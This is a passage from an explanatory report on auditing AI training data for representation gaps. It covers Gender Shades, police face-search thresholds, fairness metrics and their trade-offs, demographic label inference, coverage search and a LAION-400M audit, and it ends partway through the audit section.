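# Reviewing Training Data for Representation Gaps and Documenting Model Limitations to Reduce Bias

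## What a representation review is and what it is meant to prevent

A representation review checks whether an AI model's training set contains too little data about some groups of people. Developers correct the gaps they can and document the rest, so that others know where not to trust the model. The review is meant to prevent organisations from using a system that works well on average but badly for some of the people it affects.

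The worry comes from how machine-learning models learn what a tumour or a face looks like. Training runs the model on labelled examples and adjusts its internal numbers until the average error is low, and a small group has little effect on that average. If one group makes up 5% of the people in a test, and the model errs on 30% of them but on only 2% of everyone else, the overall error rate is 3.4%, which looks low.

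Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a formula for how a group's error depends on the data. Their term for the share of a training set that comes from a given group is its group allocation. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ examples in a training set of $n$, they model the error as

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where the other symbols are constants that depend on the group and the task. The $\sigma$ term shrinks as developers add examples from the group itself. The $\tau$ term shrinks with examples from anybody, since much of what a model learns about one group carries over to others. The last term, $\delta$, is a floor that no quantity of data removes. So a small share need not do harm: if most of a group's error sits in the $\tau$ term, other people's examples will bring it down, and if most of it sits in the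 floor, collecting more data is wasted effort.

Rolf and colleagues also concede that the number of people from each group is an imperfect proxy for representation. A set of photographs might include many older women but show nearly all of them in hospital beds.

The size of a shortfall depends on what it is measured against. This report therefore defines a representation gap as a shortfall of a group in the training data relative to either a stated reference population (usually the people on whom the model will be used) or a stated minimum number of examples.

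### The Gender Shades study

The best-known demonstration of unequal performance is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets were poorly suited to this because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned: 79.6% in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% in Adience, another benchmark. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 of 500 people.

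So they built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because women held a large share of the seats and because the African and Nordic populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification of skin type, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

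| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A buyer who saw only the last column would have learned almost nothing about the first. IBM's product misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women, on a task where random guessing would misclassify half. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would also have understated the error for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Reporting performance separately for each group is called disaggregated evaluation.

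Poorer photographs of the African members are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South African members, whose pictures were sharp and consistent and whose skin types varied most, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women. The check is weaker for the comparison groups, since only about 27 of the 437 were lighter-skinned women.

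Buolamwini and Gebru could not trace the errors to the training data, because the three companies did not mention in their documentation what data they had used. They found a representation gap in two public benchmarks and an error gap in three products, and the link between the two gaps is an inference. They were careful about it and suggested that skin colour might matter less than associated face shapes or ways of presenting gender that the training data covered poorly. Rolf and colleagues note that companies responded by collecting more data for the groups concerned, and that overall accuracy often rose as well. This fits the inference but does not prove it, because a company can change its model and its data in the same update.

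Those products are now old, and guessing sex is a different task from face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that differences between demographic groups remain in face recognition too, even though error rates in controlled settings have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that these differences persisted in the September 2026 results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

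### Too few examples, biased labels and proxies

Underrepresentation is only one way that data can make a model unfair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares it with label bias and proxies, and in the paper's experiments it usually did less damage than those two combined.

Label bias is systematic error against one group in the labels, the answers a model is trained to reproduce. A developer who wants to predict crime typically has records of arrests, which depend on where the police patrol. A developer who wants to predict illness has records of diagnoses, and people with poor access to doctors go undiagnosed. The model can match these labels perfectly and still be wrong about the group. Adding more examples with the same faulty labels only reinforces the error.

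A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that predicts a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Names on a CV can be proxies, and a browsing history can work just as well even if no single page reveals much. Deleting the ethnicity column from a dataset therefore achieves little. Suppose that past decision-makers marked down applicants from one ethnic group, and that postcode predicts ethnicity. A model trained on their decisions without ethnicity data will still reproduce the bias, because marking down applicants from that group's postcodes lowers its error.

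A head count finds neither problem. A dataset can match its reference population to the last decimal place and carry both.

### Dataset, model and integrated system

Reviewers can examine the dataset, the model or the integrated system, and a clean result for one does not show that the others are clean. A dataset review covers who is in the data and how good their labels are. A model test measures the model's outputs for each group on a fixed set of cases. The integrated system includes the model, its prompts and thresholds, other software, the people who use it and the people they use it on. Often two organisations share responsibility for this system. The provider builds and supplies the model or system, and the deployer uses it on people.

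The face search that British police use shows how much a system can differ from the model inside it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 searches a month, comparing images of unknown people with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns possible matches, which a trained user and an investigating officer then check. A threshold sets how similar two faces must be for the software to return a possible match.

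The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software at different thresholds against a database of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.9, searches for people who were not in the database produced no false matches. At 0.8, they produced a false match in 0.04% of cases for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, and the rate for Black women was 9.9%. The model and its training data were the same in both runs. Some differences remained at the stricter setting. When the person was in the database, the software found them in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

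Which of these results the public gets therefore depends partly on an administrative decision. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the change a month later. Forces had complained of losing leads because the share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

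The Home Office says that officers check every match and need further evidence before acting, and that it has bought a replacement algorithm with settings that show no significant demographic variation. The human check surely catches some errors, but it is uncertain how many. One reason for doubt, according to the Federation of American Scientists, is that the software is often more accurate than people and its mistakes cluster on hard cases, where a human checker is least likely to notice them.

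A model-level review checks the training data and the model's outputs apart from any particular product or workflow. It does not cover integration-level risk, which is the risk of unfair results that come from how people put the system together and use it, and that do not appear when the model is reviewed alone.

### Measures of unfairness

People who disagree about whether a model is fair are often using different measures. A hypothetical example shows how these measures differ. A model flags patients for a follow-up test, and doctors later establish who had the disease.

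| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ill, and missed | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy, but flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Healthy, and not flagged | 400 | 640 |

The base rate (the share of people who really are positive) is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The other measures can be calculated from the same counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
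|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all patients | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | ill and flagged ÷ all ill | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | healthy but flagged ÷ all healthy | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged share | healthy but flagged ÷ all flagged | 20% | 50% |

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates. Here it is zero. If the model had found only 120 of the 200 ill patients in group B, that group's rate would have been 60% and the gap would have been 20 percentage points.

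The false positive rate and the wrongly flagged share are easy to confuse because both count healthy people who were flagged. The false positive rate divides that count by the number of healthy people, while the wrongly flagged share divides it by the number of people flagged. A healthy patient cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance of a needless call-back and is 20% in both groups. A doctor reviewing a list of flagged patients needs the wrongly flagged share, which is half in group B.

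Which measure matters depends on how a flag affects people. In a clinic, a flag leads to care, so missed cases are the main harm and the true positive rate is a sensible measure. In a fraud investigation, a flag brings suspicion, which harms people who are wrongly flagged.

All of these measures except the selection rate depend on knowing who was truly positive, so label bias distorts them too. If doctors had never diagnosed the 40 patients in group B whom the model missed, the records would list 160 ill patients and the model would appear to have found every one.

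### What the impossibility result rules out

In the example, two measures are equal across the groups and one is far apart. That is no accident of the numbers. Write $b$ for the base rate and $w$ for the wrongly flagged share. The ratio of wrongly to rightly flagged people is $w/(1-w)$, and rearranging the definitions gives

$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{true positive rate} \times \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{w}{1-w}$$

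If two groups have different base rates but the same true positive rate and the same wrongly flagged share, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the developer lowers group B's wrongly flagged share to group A's 20% and still finds 160 of its ill patients. The model can then flag only 40 healthy people in group B, a false positive rate of 5%. Healthy people in group A are now four times as likely as those in group B to get a needless call-back.

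Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for models that give each person a probability. They set out three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people whom the model scores at 30%, about 30% are real positives, and this holds in each group and for every score.
- Balance for the positive class: real positives have the same average score in both groups.
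- Balance for the negative class: real negatives have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Approximately satisfying all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any scoring method, including human judgement.

The yes-or-no formula allows an exception that the theorem rules out. If a model never flags anyone wrongly, its false positive rate is zero in every group, so all three quantities in the formula can match across groups even though the model still misses people who are ill. But an unflagged patient's chance of being ill would then differ by group, which breaks calibration. In the example, with no false positives, about 17% of unflagged patients in group A would be ill, against 5% in group B.

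American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics pointed out that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that each side was relying on a different fairness condition.

A developer can sometimes narrow several gaps at once without contradicting the theorem. Suppose an earlier version of the clinic's model found only 120 of the ill patients in group B and flagged 180 healthy ones, but performed the same on group A as the present version. Going from the earlier version to the present one closes a 20-point gap in true positive rates and a 2.5-point gap in false positive rates. It also cuts the gap in the wrongly flagged share from 40 points to 30, and the gap in selection rates from 20 points to 18. Every gap shrinks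 because the model gets better at judging group B. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only when such improvements run out, so a developer who has not yet looked for them cannot cite the theorem as a reason to leave a disparity alone.

### The order of the work

1. Choose the groups to count.
2. Measure each group's presence in the data against a stated yardstick.
3. Test whether a gap in the data affects the model's performance.
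4. Find the cause of any disparity.
5. Correct it, with a remedy that fits the cause.
6. Document what remains, in a datasheet for the dataset and a model card for the model.
7. Test the integrated system in use.

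## Choosing the groups to count and measuring who is missing

Before counting anybody, a developer has to choose a standard of comparison. The usual choices are to match the population, to give every group an equal share, or to guarantee every group a minimum count. Suppose that 3% of the records in a dataset come from one ethnic group. That is a shortfall if the group makes up 12% of the people the model is used to assess, but a surplus if it makes up only 1%. If the dataset is very large, 3% may be enough for the model's needs.

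### Three standards of comparison

Matching means that each group's share of the data equals its share of the reference population. Training then reduces the average error over the same mix of people the system will be used on, so matching tends to favour overall accuracy. But a dataset that matches the population contains few members of small groups. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical dataset on adults, 5% of whom are pregnant. Perfect random sampling would still give a model little data on pregnancy, and even less on pregnancy after 40.

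Equal shares of the training data give the model as many examples of the smallest group as of the largest. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, pooled public collections of face photographs and balanced them across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. A classifier trained on the resulting dataset recognised 72% of Black women as women, compared with 65% and 55% for classifiers trained on the two main source collections, though overall accuracy fell slightly. These figures are only loosely comparable because the paper splits each dataset into its own training and test images, so the three classifiers were apparently tested on different photographs.

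In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) ran a more controlled comparison using census records of 195,665 working people in California. They trained models to predict income, using samples a fifth the size of the full training set. One sample matched the population by age, sex and race. Another favoured unusual people, meaning those whose records had few close neighbours in the data. The matched sample gave almost the same average error as the full data, while the sample of unusual people gave an error about 5% higher. But the second sample also narrowed the gap between the predictions for White people and Native Americans from 0.229 to 0.164, on a scale from 0 to 1. Native Americans make up only 0.9% of the records. This gap doesn't take into account whether the predictions are accurate. A measure that allows for people's actual incomes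 also improved, from 0.0016 to 0.0010, though it was tiny to begin with.

A minimum count is the easiest standard to meet. Shahbazi and colleagues compare it with a rule that the less represented sex must number at least 80% of the other. In a dataset of 1,000 people with fewer women than men, that rule requires at least 445 women, compared with 100 under a minimum count of that size.

It is difficult to choose the minimum number of records each group needs. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, cite rules of thumb of about 30 records, or 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. These come from statistics and survey research, where the aim is to estimate an average. Training a model can take far more records. An example in *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) assumes a minimum of 200 patients, so a group of 150 is too small there, even though it easily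 meets the rules of thumb. In their own experiment with a simple decision tree, Asudeh and colleagues found that the benefit of extra records tailed off at around 40. However, they measured accuracy on only 20 people, so a single person changed it by five percentage points.

No dataset can match a skewed population and also give its groups equal shares. A developer can, however, match the population and then add records for any group that falls below a minimum count. This seems the safest default for a review meant to find the people a model may fail, because matching alone allows a tiny group to have only a handful of records.

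### What "representative" leaves unsaid

Developers often skip this choice by calling a dataset representative. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) found that some writers use the word to mean a proportional match and others to mean equal representation. Two people can therefore agree that a dataset should be representative but want different datasets. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two 2021 conferences. They found claims to cover a wide variety of cases in 93 papers and claims to mirror a population in 25, with both claims in some papers. They also found 12 papers that described their data as representative without any justification.

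The word also does not specify which population the data should represent, on which attributes, or at what date. The date can matter a great deal. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black applicants the same premiums as white applicants for two-thirds of the benefit, and justified this with death rates from the 1870 census and other data. Campaigners replied that figures shaped by slavery could not represent the future of free people, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed.

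The reference population is also sometimes unknown. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that even the US census often undercounts minorities, so a dataset could match it perfectly and inherit the undercount. Current customers can be an even worse reference. If a product works badly for a group, people in that group leave, and their absence from the training data then looks normal.

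A developer can avoid most of this by writing out the full standard, such as "adults registered with clinics in the region in 2026, represented in proportion by sex, age band and ethnicity, with at least 200 records for each group".

### Which groups to count

The categories in anti-discrimination law, such as sex, ethnicity, age and disability, are the obvious place to start. Official statistics use similar categories, so reference figures are fairly easy to find.

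But these categories are coarse. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) objects that the racial categories in face datasets span whole continents and put people who look very different under one label. A fairness test that uses only those categories cannot detect bias against an ethnic group within one of them. Research datasets often use even coarser categories. Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets, two of which divide people by ethnicity into "Caucasian" and "other". Under that scheme, a dataset could contain no Asian people without showing a shortfall.

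Developers should also count people by traits that are relevant to the task, whether or not the law protects those traits. Skin type matters for a model that diagnoses skin conditions. Geography can matter too. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of clinical machine-learning studies which found that 71% of the studies drew patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that none drew patients from 34 other states.

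It is hard to know in advance which traits matter. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, examined models for early detection of diabetes and cardiovascular disease in a large health cohort. Their analysis suggested that better representation of age groups might narrow differences in performance, while differences by sex and education seemed unrelated to representation. A developer who had counted only men and women would have missed age, where more data might help. Vethman and colleagues also argue that representation includes who defines the data and who decides whether to use AI, which is a reason to ask affected people which groups they would count.

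### Why intersections outrun the data

*Gender Shades* showed why looking at one attribute at a time is not enough, since the products it tested did far worse on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* that $q$ yes-or-no attributes produce $2^q$ subgroups. Ten attributes give 1,024 subgroups, so a dataset of 20,000 records would hold fewer than 20 for each, even if it were perfectly balanced.

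Kim and colleagues, who aim to train fair models, keep the intersections that have enough records and add back every group defined by a single attribute. This is also a sensible way to choose which groups to test a model on, but people in the smallest intersections then appear in the analysis only as members of broader groups, such as women or people over 65. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) concede that neglecting small subgroups is a failing of the technical approach, but still see merit in evaluating every subgroup large enough to evaluate.

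A reviewer can report that a dataset includes only four people from a group, even though four are too few to give a useful estimate of a model's error rate. Comparing that count with the population is harder, because official statistics seldom cover groups defined by several traits at once. Without those statistics, the reviewer cannot calculate the group's shortfall against the population and has to use a minimum count instead.

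### Where the group labels come from

Counting by group requires a group label for every record, and most datasets don't include these labels. A developer can ask people which group they belong to, have an observer judge, or infer the label from other information.

Researchers usually check other methods against self-report. Self-report also gives people the most control, since they know about the question and can decline to answer. But those who decline may differ from those who answer, and the answer can depend on who is asking. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) notes that people may give one race to an anonymous census and another on a mortgage application. It may also be impossible to ask the people in old records or in data gathered from the web.

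An observer's label records how a person looks to somebody else. That may be what a reviewer needs when the concern is how a camera or a prejudiced official will treat people. It is a poor substitute for identity, though, and researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) criticises studies that try to infer people's gender and then check their results against annotators' guesses, which can be made without those people's knowledge.

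Inference is the cheapest method and can cover millions of records. The usual American technique is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a surname with an address:

$$\Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto \Pr(\text{surname} \mid \text{race}) \times \Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{area})$$

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 Asian people and 1 in 10,000 White people have a certain surname, and that someone with that surname lives in an area that is 20% Asian and 80% White. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area gives 0.0002 for Asian and 0.00008 for White, so the probability that the person is Asian is 0.0002 / 0.00028, or about 71%. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group.

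*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG assigns the wrong race to 15.1% of Florida voters and often labels members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of voters in six states. That version correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference came from women who had married and taken the surname of a partner of another race. In North Carolina, where old voter files preserve earlier surnames, the method recognised 10.9% of such Hispanic women by their present surname and 50.6% by their earlier one. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) also mentions reports that BISG is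 less accurate for younger people, possibly because its census figures are old.

Inferring gender from first names has similar weaknesses. In a survey of public transport passengers, *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) found that inferred gender matched self-reported gender 94% of the time overall, but about 87% of the time for Black and Asian names. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) points out that the tools return only "male" or "female", so they cannot label a non-binary person correctly. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women.

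Language models have not removed the problem. Pipal and colleagues gave the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters to several tools and compared the tools' answers with the voters' own. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, labelled only half of the voters but was right on 89.3% of those, the highest rate in the test. An older tool called pyethnicity labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. On the voters that Haiku had labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, so Haiku's apparent lead came from leaving out the harder names. Haiku also answered "unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so any count that dropped unlabelled records would undercount them.

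Setting a high confidence threshold has much the same effect, because names typical of one group may be more informative than names typical of another. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* found that, with first names, every threshold below 96% overstated the White share of the population.

Developers can label millions of web images by inferring people's demographic groups from the photographs, but the labels will contain the same kind of errors. A developer who used the IBM gender classifier tested in *Gender Shades* to count women in a dataset would have missed many darker-skinned women, the group that most needed checking.

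These errors can make a representation gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 600 of 20,000 records come from a certain group, and that a tool recognises 80% of the group's members but wrongly adds 3% of everyone else. It finds 480 of the 600 and adds 582 other people, so the group appears to have 1,062 records, or 5.3% of the data instead of 3%. More than half of those 1,062 are not members at all. If both error rates are known, a developer can work back to the true share:

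$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - \text{wrongly added rate}}{\text{recognition rate} - \text{wrongly added rate}} = \frac{5.31 - 3}{80 - 3} = 3\%$$

This correction requires error rates from people like those in the dataset, so the developer still has to ask a sample of them. It also assumes that the tool labels everyone. Pipal and colleagues found that a single such correction cannot fix the bias that results when labels are missing more often for some people than for others.

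Consent is weakest for inferred labels. People whose ethnicity a company has guessed from their surname will probably never find out, so they cannot correct a mistake. Even where the law allows such guesses, a developer who needs only a count can limit the harm by keeping the totals and deleting the individual labels.

### The objection to counting

Some scholars object to the categories themselves. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness research reduces race to a single variable with a handful of values, which strips out the history that makes race matter and treats the groups as interchangeable. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) argues that a system that uses racial categories reinforces them, even when its use of them is "fair".

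Benthall and Haynes also answer this objection, arguing that systems that learn from broad population data without considering race will reflect the racial inequality of society. For a representation review, I think this answer outweighs the objection. If reviewers refused to count by race, proxies for race would remain in the data, and no one could show that a group was underrepresented. The objection is stronger against a system that uses a racial label to decide what happens to an individual.

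*Towards a Critical Race Methodology* recommends that developers explain how they chose and measured their categories. Letting people tick several boxes or describe themselves also helps. So does keeping the detailed answers, because an analyst can merge narrow categories later but cannot split broad ones.

### Measuring the shortfall

Once the records have labels, the arithmetic is simple. Let $n_g$ be the number of records from group $g$ in a dataset of $n$, and let $p_g$ be the group's share of the reference population. Two measures compare them:

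$$\text{ratio}_g = \frac{n_g/n}{p_g} \qquad\qquad \text{difference}_g = \frac{n_g}{n} - p_g$$

Here is a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 records.

| Group | Share of users | Share of data | Records | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 14,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 15% | 15% | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 12% | 3% | 600 | 0.25 | −9 |
| D | 3% | 12% | 2,400 | 4.00 | +9 |

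Group C has a quarter of the records it would have if its share of the data matched its share of users. Both the ratio of these shares and the difference between them show this gap, but they give different results for small groups. If a group makes up 0.5% of users and is missing from the data entirely, its ratio is zero, the worst possible, while its difference is only half a percentage point.

The same weakness affects a more sophisticated measure that Němeček and colleagues use, the maximum subgroup discrepancy. It is the largest difference in prevalence between two populations for any combination of attributes:

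$$\max_{S}\; \left|\, P_{\text{data}}(S) - P_{\text{users}}(S) \,\right|$$

Here $S$ runs over every group and intersection, and an optimisation program finds the worst one without listing them all. The result is a specific group, which makes it easy to act on. But a small intersection can never produce a large difference, so the program will rarely return one.

Evenness measures ask how equally the groups share the dataset. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) collects many of them, several borrowed from ecologists who measure the diversity of species. A common one is the Shannon evenness index:

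$$\text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_g s_g \ln s_g}{\ln R}$$

where $s_g$ is a group's share of the data and $R$ is the number of groups present. It equals 1 when all the groups present are the same size and approaches 0 when one of them dominates.

In the example, evenness is 0.64 for both the data and the users, which could be mistaken for a perfect match. Groups C and D have swapped places, but the index does not depend on which group has which share. It also leaves out absent groups. If C and D were removed and A and B had equal shares, evenness would rise to 1. A reviewer who reports evenness should therefore also report how many of the expected groups are present. Using evenness also assumes that equal shares are ideal. *Biased Heritage* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by comparing each dataset with an imaginary one in which every group has the same share.

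A simpler alternative is to divide the size of the smallest group by the size of the largest, as Bahiru and colleagues do across intersections of age, gender and race. For the four groups here, the ratio is 600 ÷ 14,000, or about 0.04. This shows that the smallest group is much smaller than the largest, but it doesn't reflect the sizes of the groups in between.

None of these measures accounts for the labels the model learns to predict. Half the faces in a dataset could belong to women, but if most of the women are smiling and most of the men are not, a model might learn to associate women with happiness. Repeating the count for each label would reveal the imbalance.

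### Finding the combinations that fall short

Coverage is the number of records that match a given combination of attributes. A combination is uncovered if its coverage is below the chosen minimum. Checking every combination separately soon becomes impractical, so Asudeh and colleagues use the fact that adding a condition can never increase the number of matching records. If a combination is uncovered, every narrower version of it is uncovered too, and the search can skip those versions.

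Suppose the minimum is 30 records. The search starts with the whole dataset and adds conditions one at a time. Group C has 600 records, including 290 for women and 41 for people over 65. Across all the groups, there are 1,500 records for women over 65. All these counts meet the minimum. But only 18 records are for women over 65 in group C, so the search reports them. It does not check women over 65 in group C who live in the countryside, because they cannot have more than 18 records.

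Asudeh and colleagues call this a maximal uncovered pattern, meaning a combination that has too few records but would have enough if any one of its conditions were removed. Listing only these patterns keeps the output short enough to read. The search can also start from the narrowest combinations, which is quicker when most combinations have enough records. Their fastest method adds conditions until it finds a combination with too few records, then removes conditions to find the broadest version that still has too few. It then skips all broader and narrower versions of that combination.

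They tried this on records of 6,889 people whom the COMPAS tool had scored, using sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven kinds of marital status. Each category on its own met the minimum of ten records, but the search still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two attributes. One of these was widowed Hispanic people. The data included only two, both of whom had offended repeatedly, which is a poor basis for predicting whether others in the group will reoffend.

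Someone who knows the subject has to go through the list, because some combinations are impossible or too rare to matter. The list can be long. For 1,000 rental listings with 13 yes-or-no features and a minimum of 50, the search found several thousand patterns, though fewer than 40 involved just two features. Patterns with the fewest conditions usually deserve attention first, since they describe the broadest gaps.

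The example of the 18 women shows how much a reviewer's conclusion depends on the measure. Suppose their group makes up 1% of users, and the reviewer accepts a ratio of at least 0.8, a difference of up to one percentage point, and a minimum of 30 records.

| Measure | Group C | Women over 65 in group C |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.25, fails | 0.09, fails |
| Difference | 9 points short, fails | 0.91 points short, passes |
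| Minimum count | 600, passes | 18, fails |

A group can also match its share of the population and still fall below the minimum count. For example, a group that makes up 0.1% of users may also make up 0.1% of the dataset, but have only 20 records.

The number of new records needed also depends on the standard chosen. Adding 12 women over 65 from group C would bring that intersection up to the minimum. Raising group C to 12% of the data would take 2,046 new records. Making every group at least 80% as large as group A would take 27,600, more than the whole dataset contains now. Before collecting any of these records, the developer should test whether the shortfall affects the model's results.

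## Reviewing web-scale training data

Language models and image generators learn from text and pictures scraped from the web, which have no columns giving each person's sex, age or ethnicity. A reviewer therefore cannot count groups as they would in a table with one row per person.

Web-scale training data has no obvious reference population. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so it is unclear whether its data should match the world's population, the speakers of one language or the people who write online. The data is also too large for anyone to look through in full. LAION-400M, a public collection often used to train image models, has 400 million captioned images, and looking at each for one second would take more than 12 years without a break.

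"Who is in the data" is ambiguous for web text, because a page can be by older people or about them. A collection could contain many articles on dementia care but almost nothing by anyone over 80.

Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024), in *SoUnD Framework*, suggest asking who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two occur together. To find out who is in it, a reviewer looks for people and for signs of identity such as pronouns, dialect or skin tone. The other content might be medical, violent or sexual. Crossing every group with every kind of content would give too many results, so they advise starting with broad questions and narrowing down. They also ask reviewers to record whether each result comes straight from the data or from a classifier, since a classifier adds errors. They set no threshold for an acceptable share, because it is often unknown how changing such data would affect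 the finished model.

### Counting words and places

Counting keywords is the method that requires the fewest resources. In C4, an English web collection of 356 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Díaz and colleagues counted about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They could not count non-binary people's pronouns, because software cannot reliably tell a singular "they" from a plural one.

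Terms for old age appeared only 110,000 times, and the words most associated with them included "dementia" and "degeneration". More text of the same kind would raise the count but also strengthen those associations.

Word lists also go out of date, and the same word can point to different groups. Hispanic surnames, for example, are common in the Philippines as well as in Latin America.

Counting the countries mentioned in captions is hard because "Buffalo" may mean a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 5,000 hand-labelled web captions. Matching place names alone found 28% of the countries the captions referred to. A language model with access to a database of place names found 93%, and 91% of its answers were right.

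They then applied this second method to English captions for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three large image collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images whose captions gave a location. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share of these images was strongly correlated with its GDP (a correlation of 0.82).

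Part of this comes from the choice of language. South America's share was 26.4% in Spanish captions, so a developer who keeps only English text largely determines which countries the data will show. The method also misses every caption that names no place, and people may be less likely to name their home country when they are in it.

For some objects, Basu and colleagues could compare each country's share of the images with its actual share of the objects. On average, 33.8% of countries had fewer images than their share of the objects would predict. Reviewers may therefore be able to find a reference population for a specific object, such as houses, even if nobody can say who the data as a whole should represent.

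### The LAION-400M audit

Captions rarely describe the people in a picture in much detail. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore used software to label people across the whole collection.

The collection is a list of web addresses, and images disappear over time, so their copy, downloaded in September 2022, had about 376 million of the original image-caption pairs. They ran an object detector to draw a box around each person, with a low confidence threshold so that it would miss few people. It drew about 277 million boxes. A person checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were boxed correctly, 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for someone.

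Next they discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, because automatic labels don't reliably match human ones for boxes that small. That left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

To label gender, the researchers ran three million boxes through three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Each model labelled each box "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers picked 100,000 boxes that all three models had labelled the same way, although for some "mixed" boxes two matching labels were enough. They used most of these to train a smaller, faster classifier, which then labelled all 200 million boxes.

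They built the ethnicity classifier in much the same way, with seven categories and an "unclear" option, but they first searched captions for related countries and terms so that each label had some evidence besides a person's looks.

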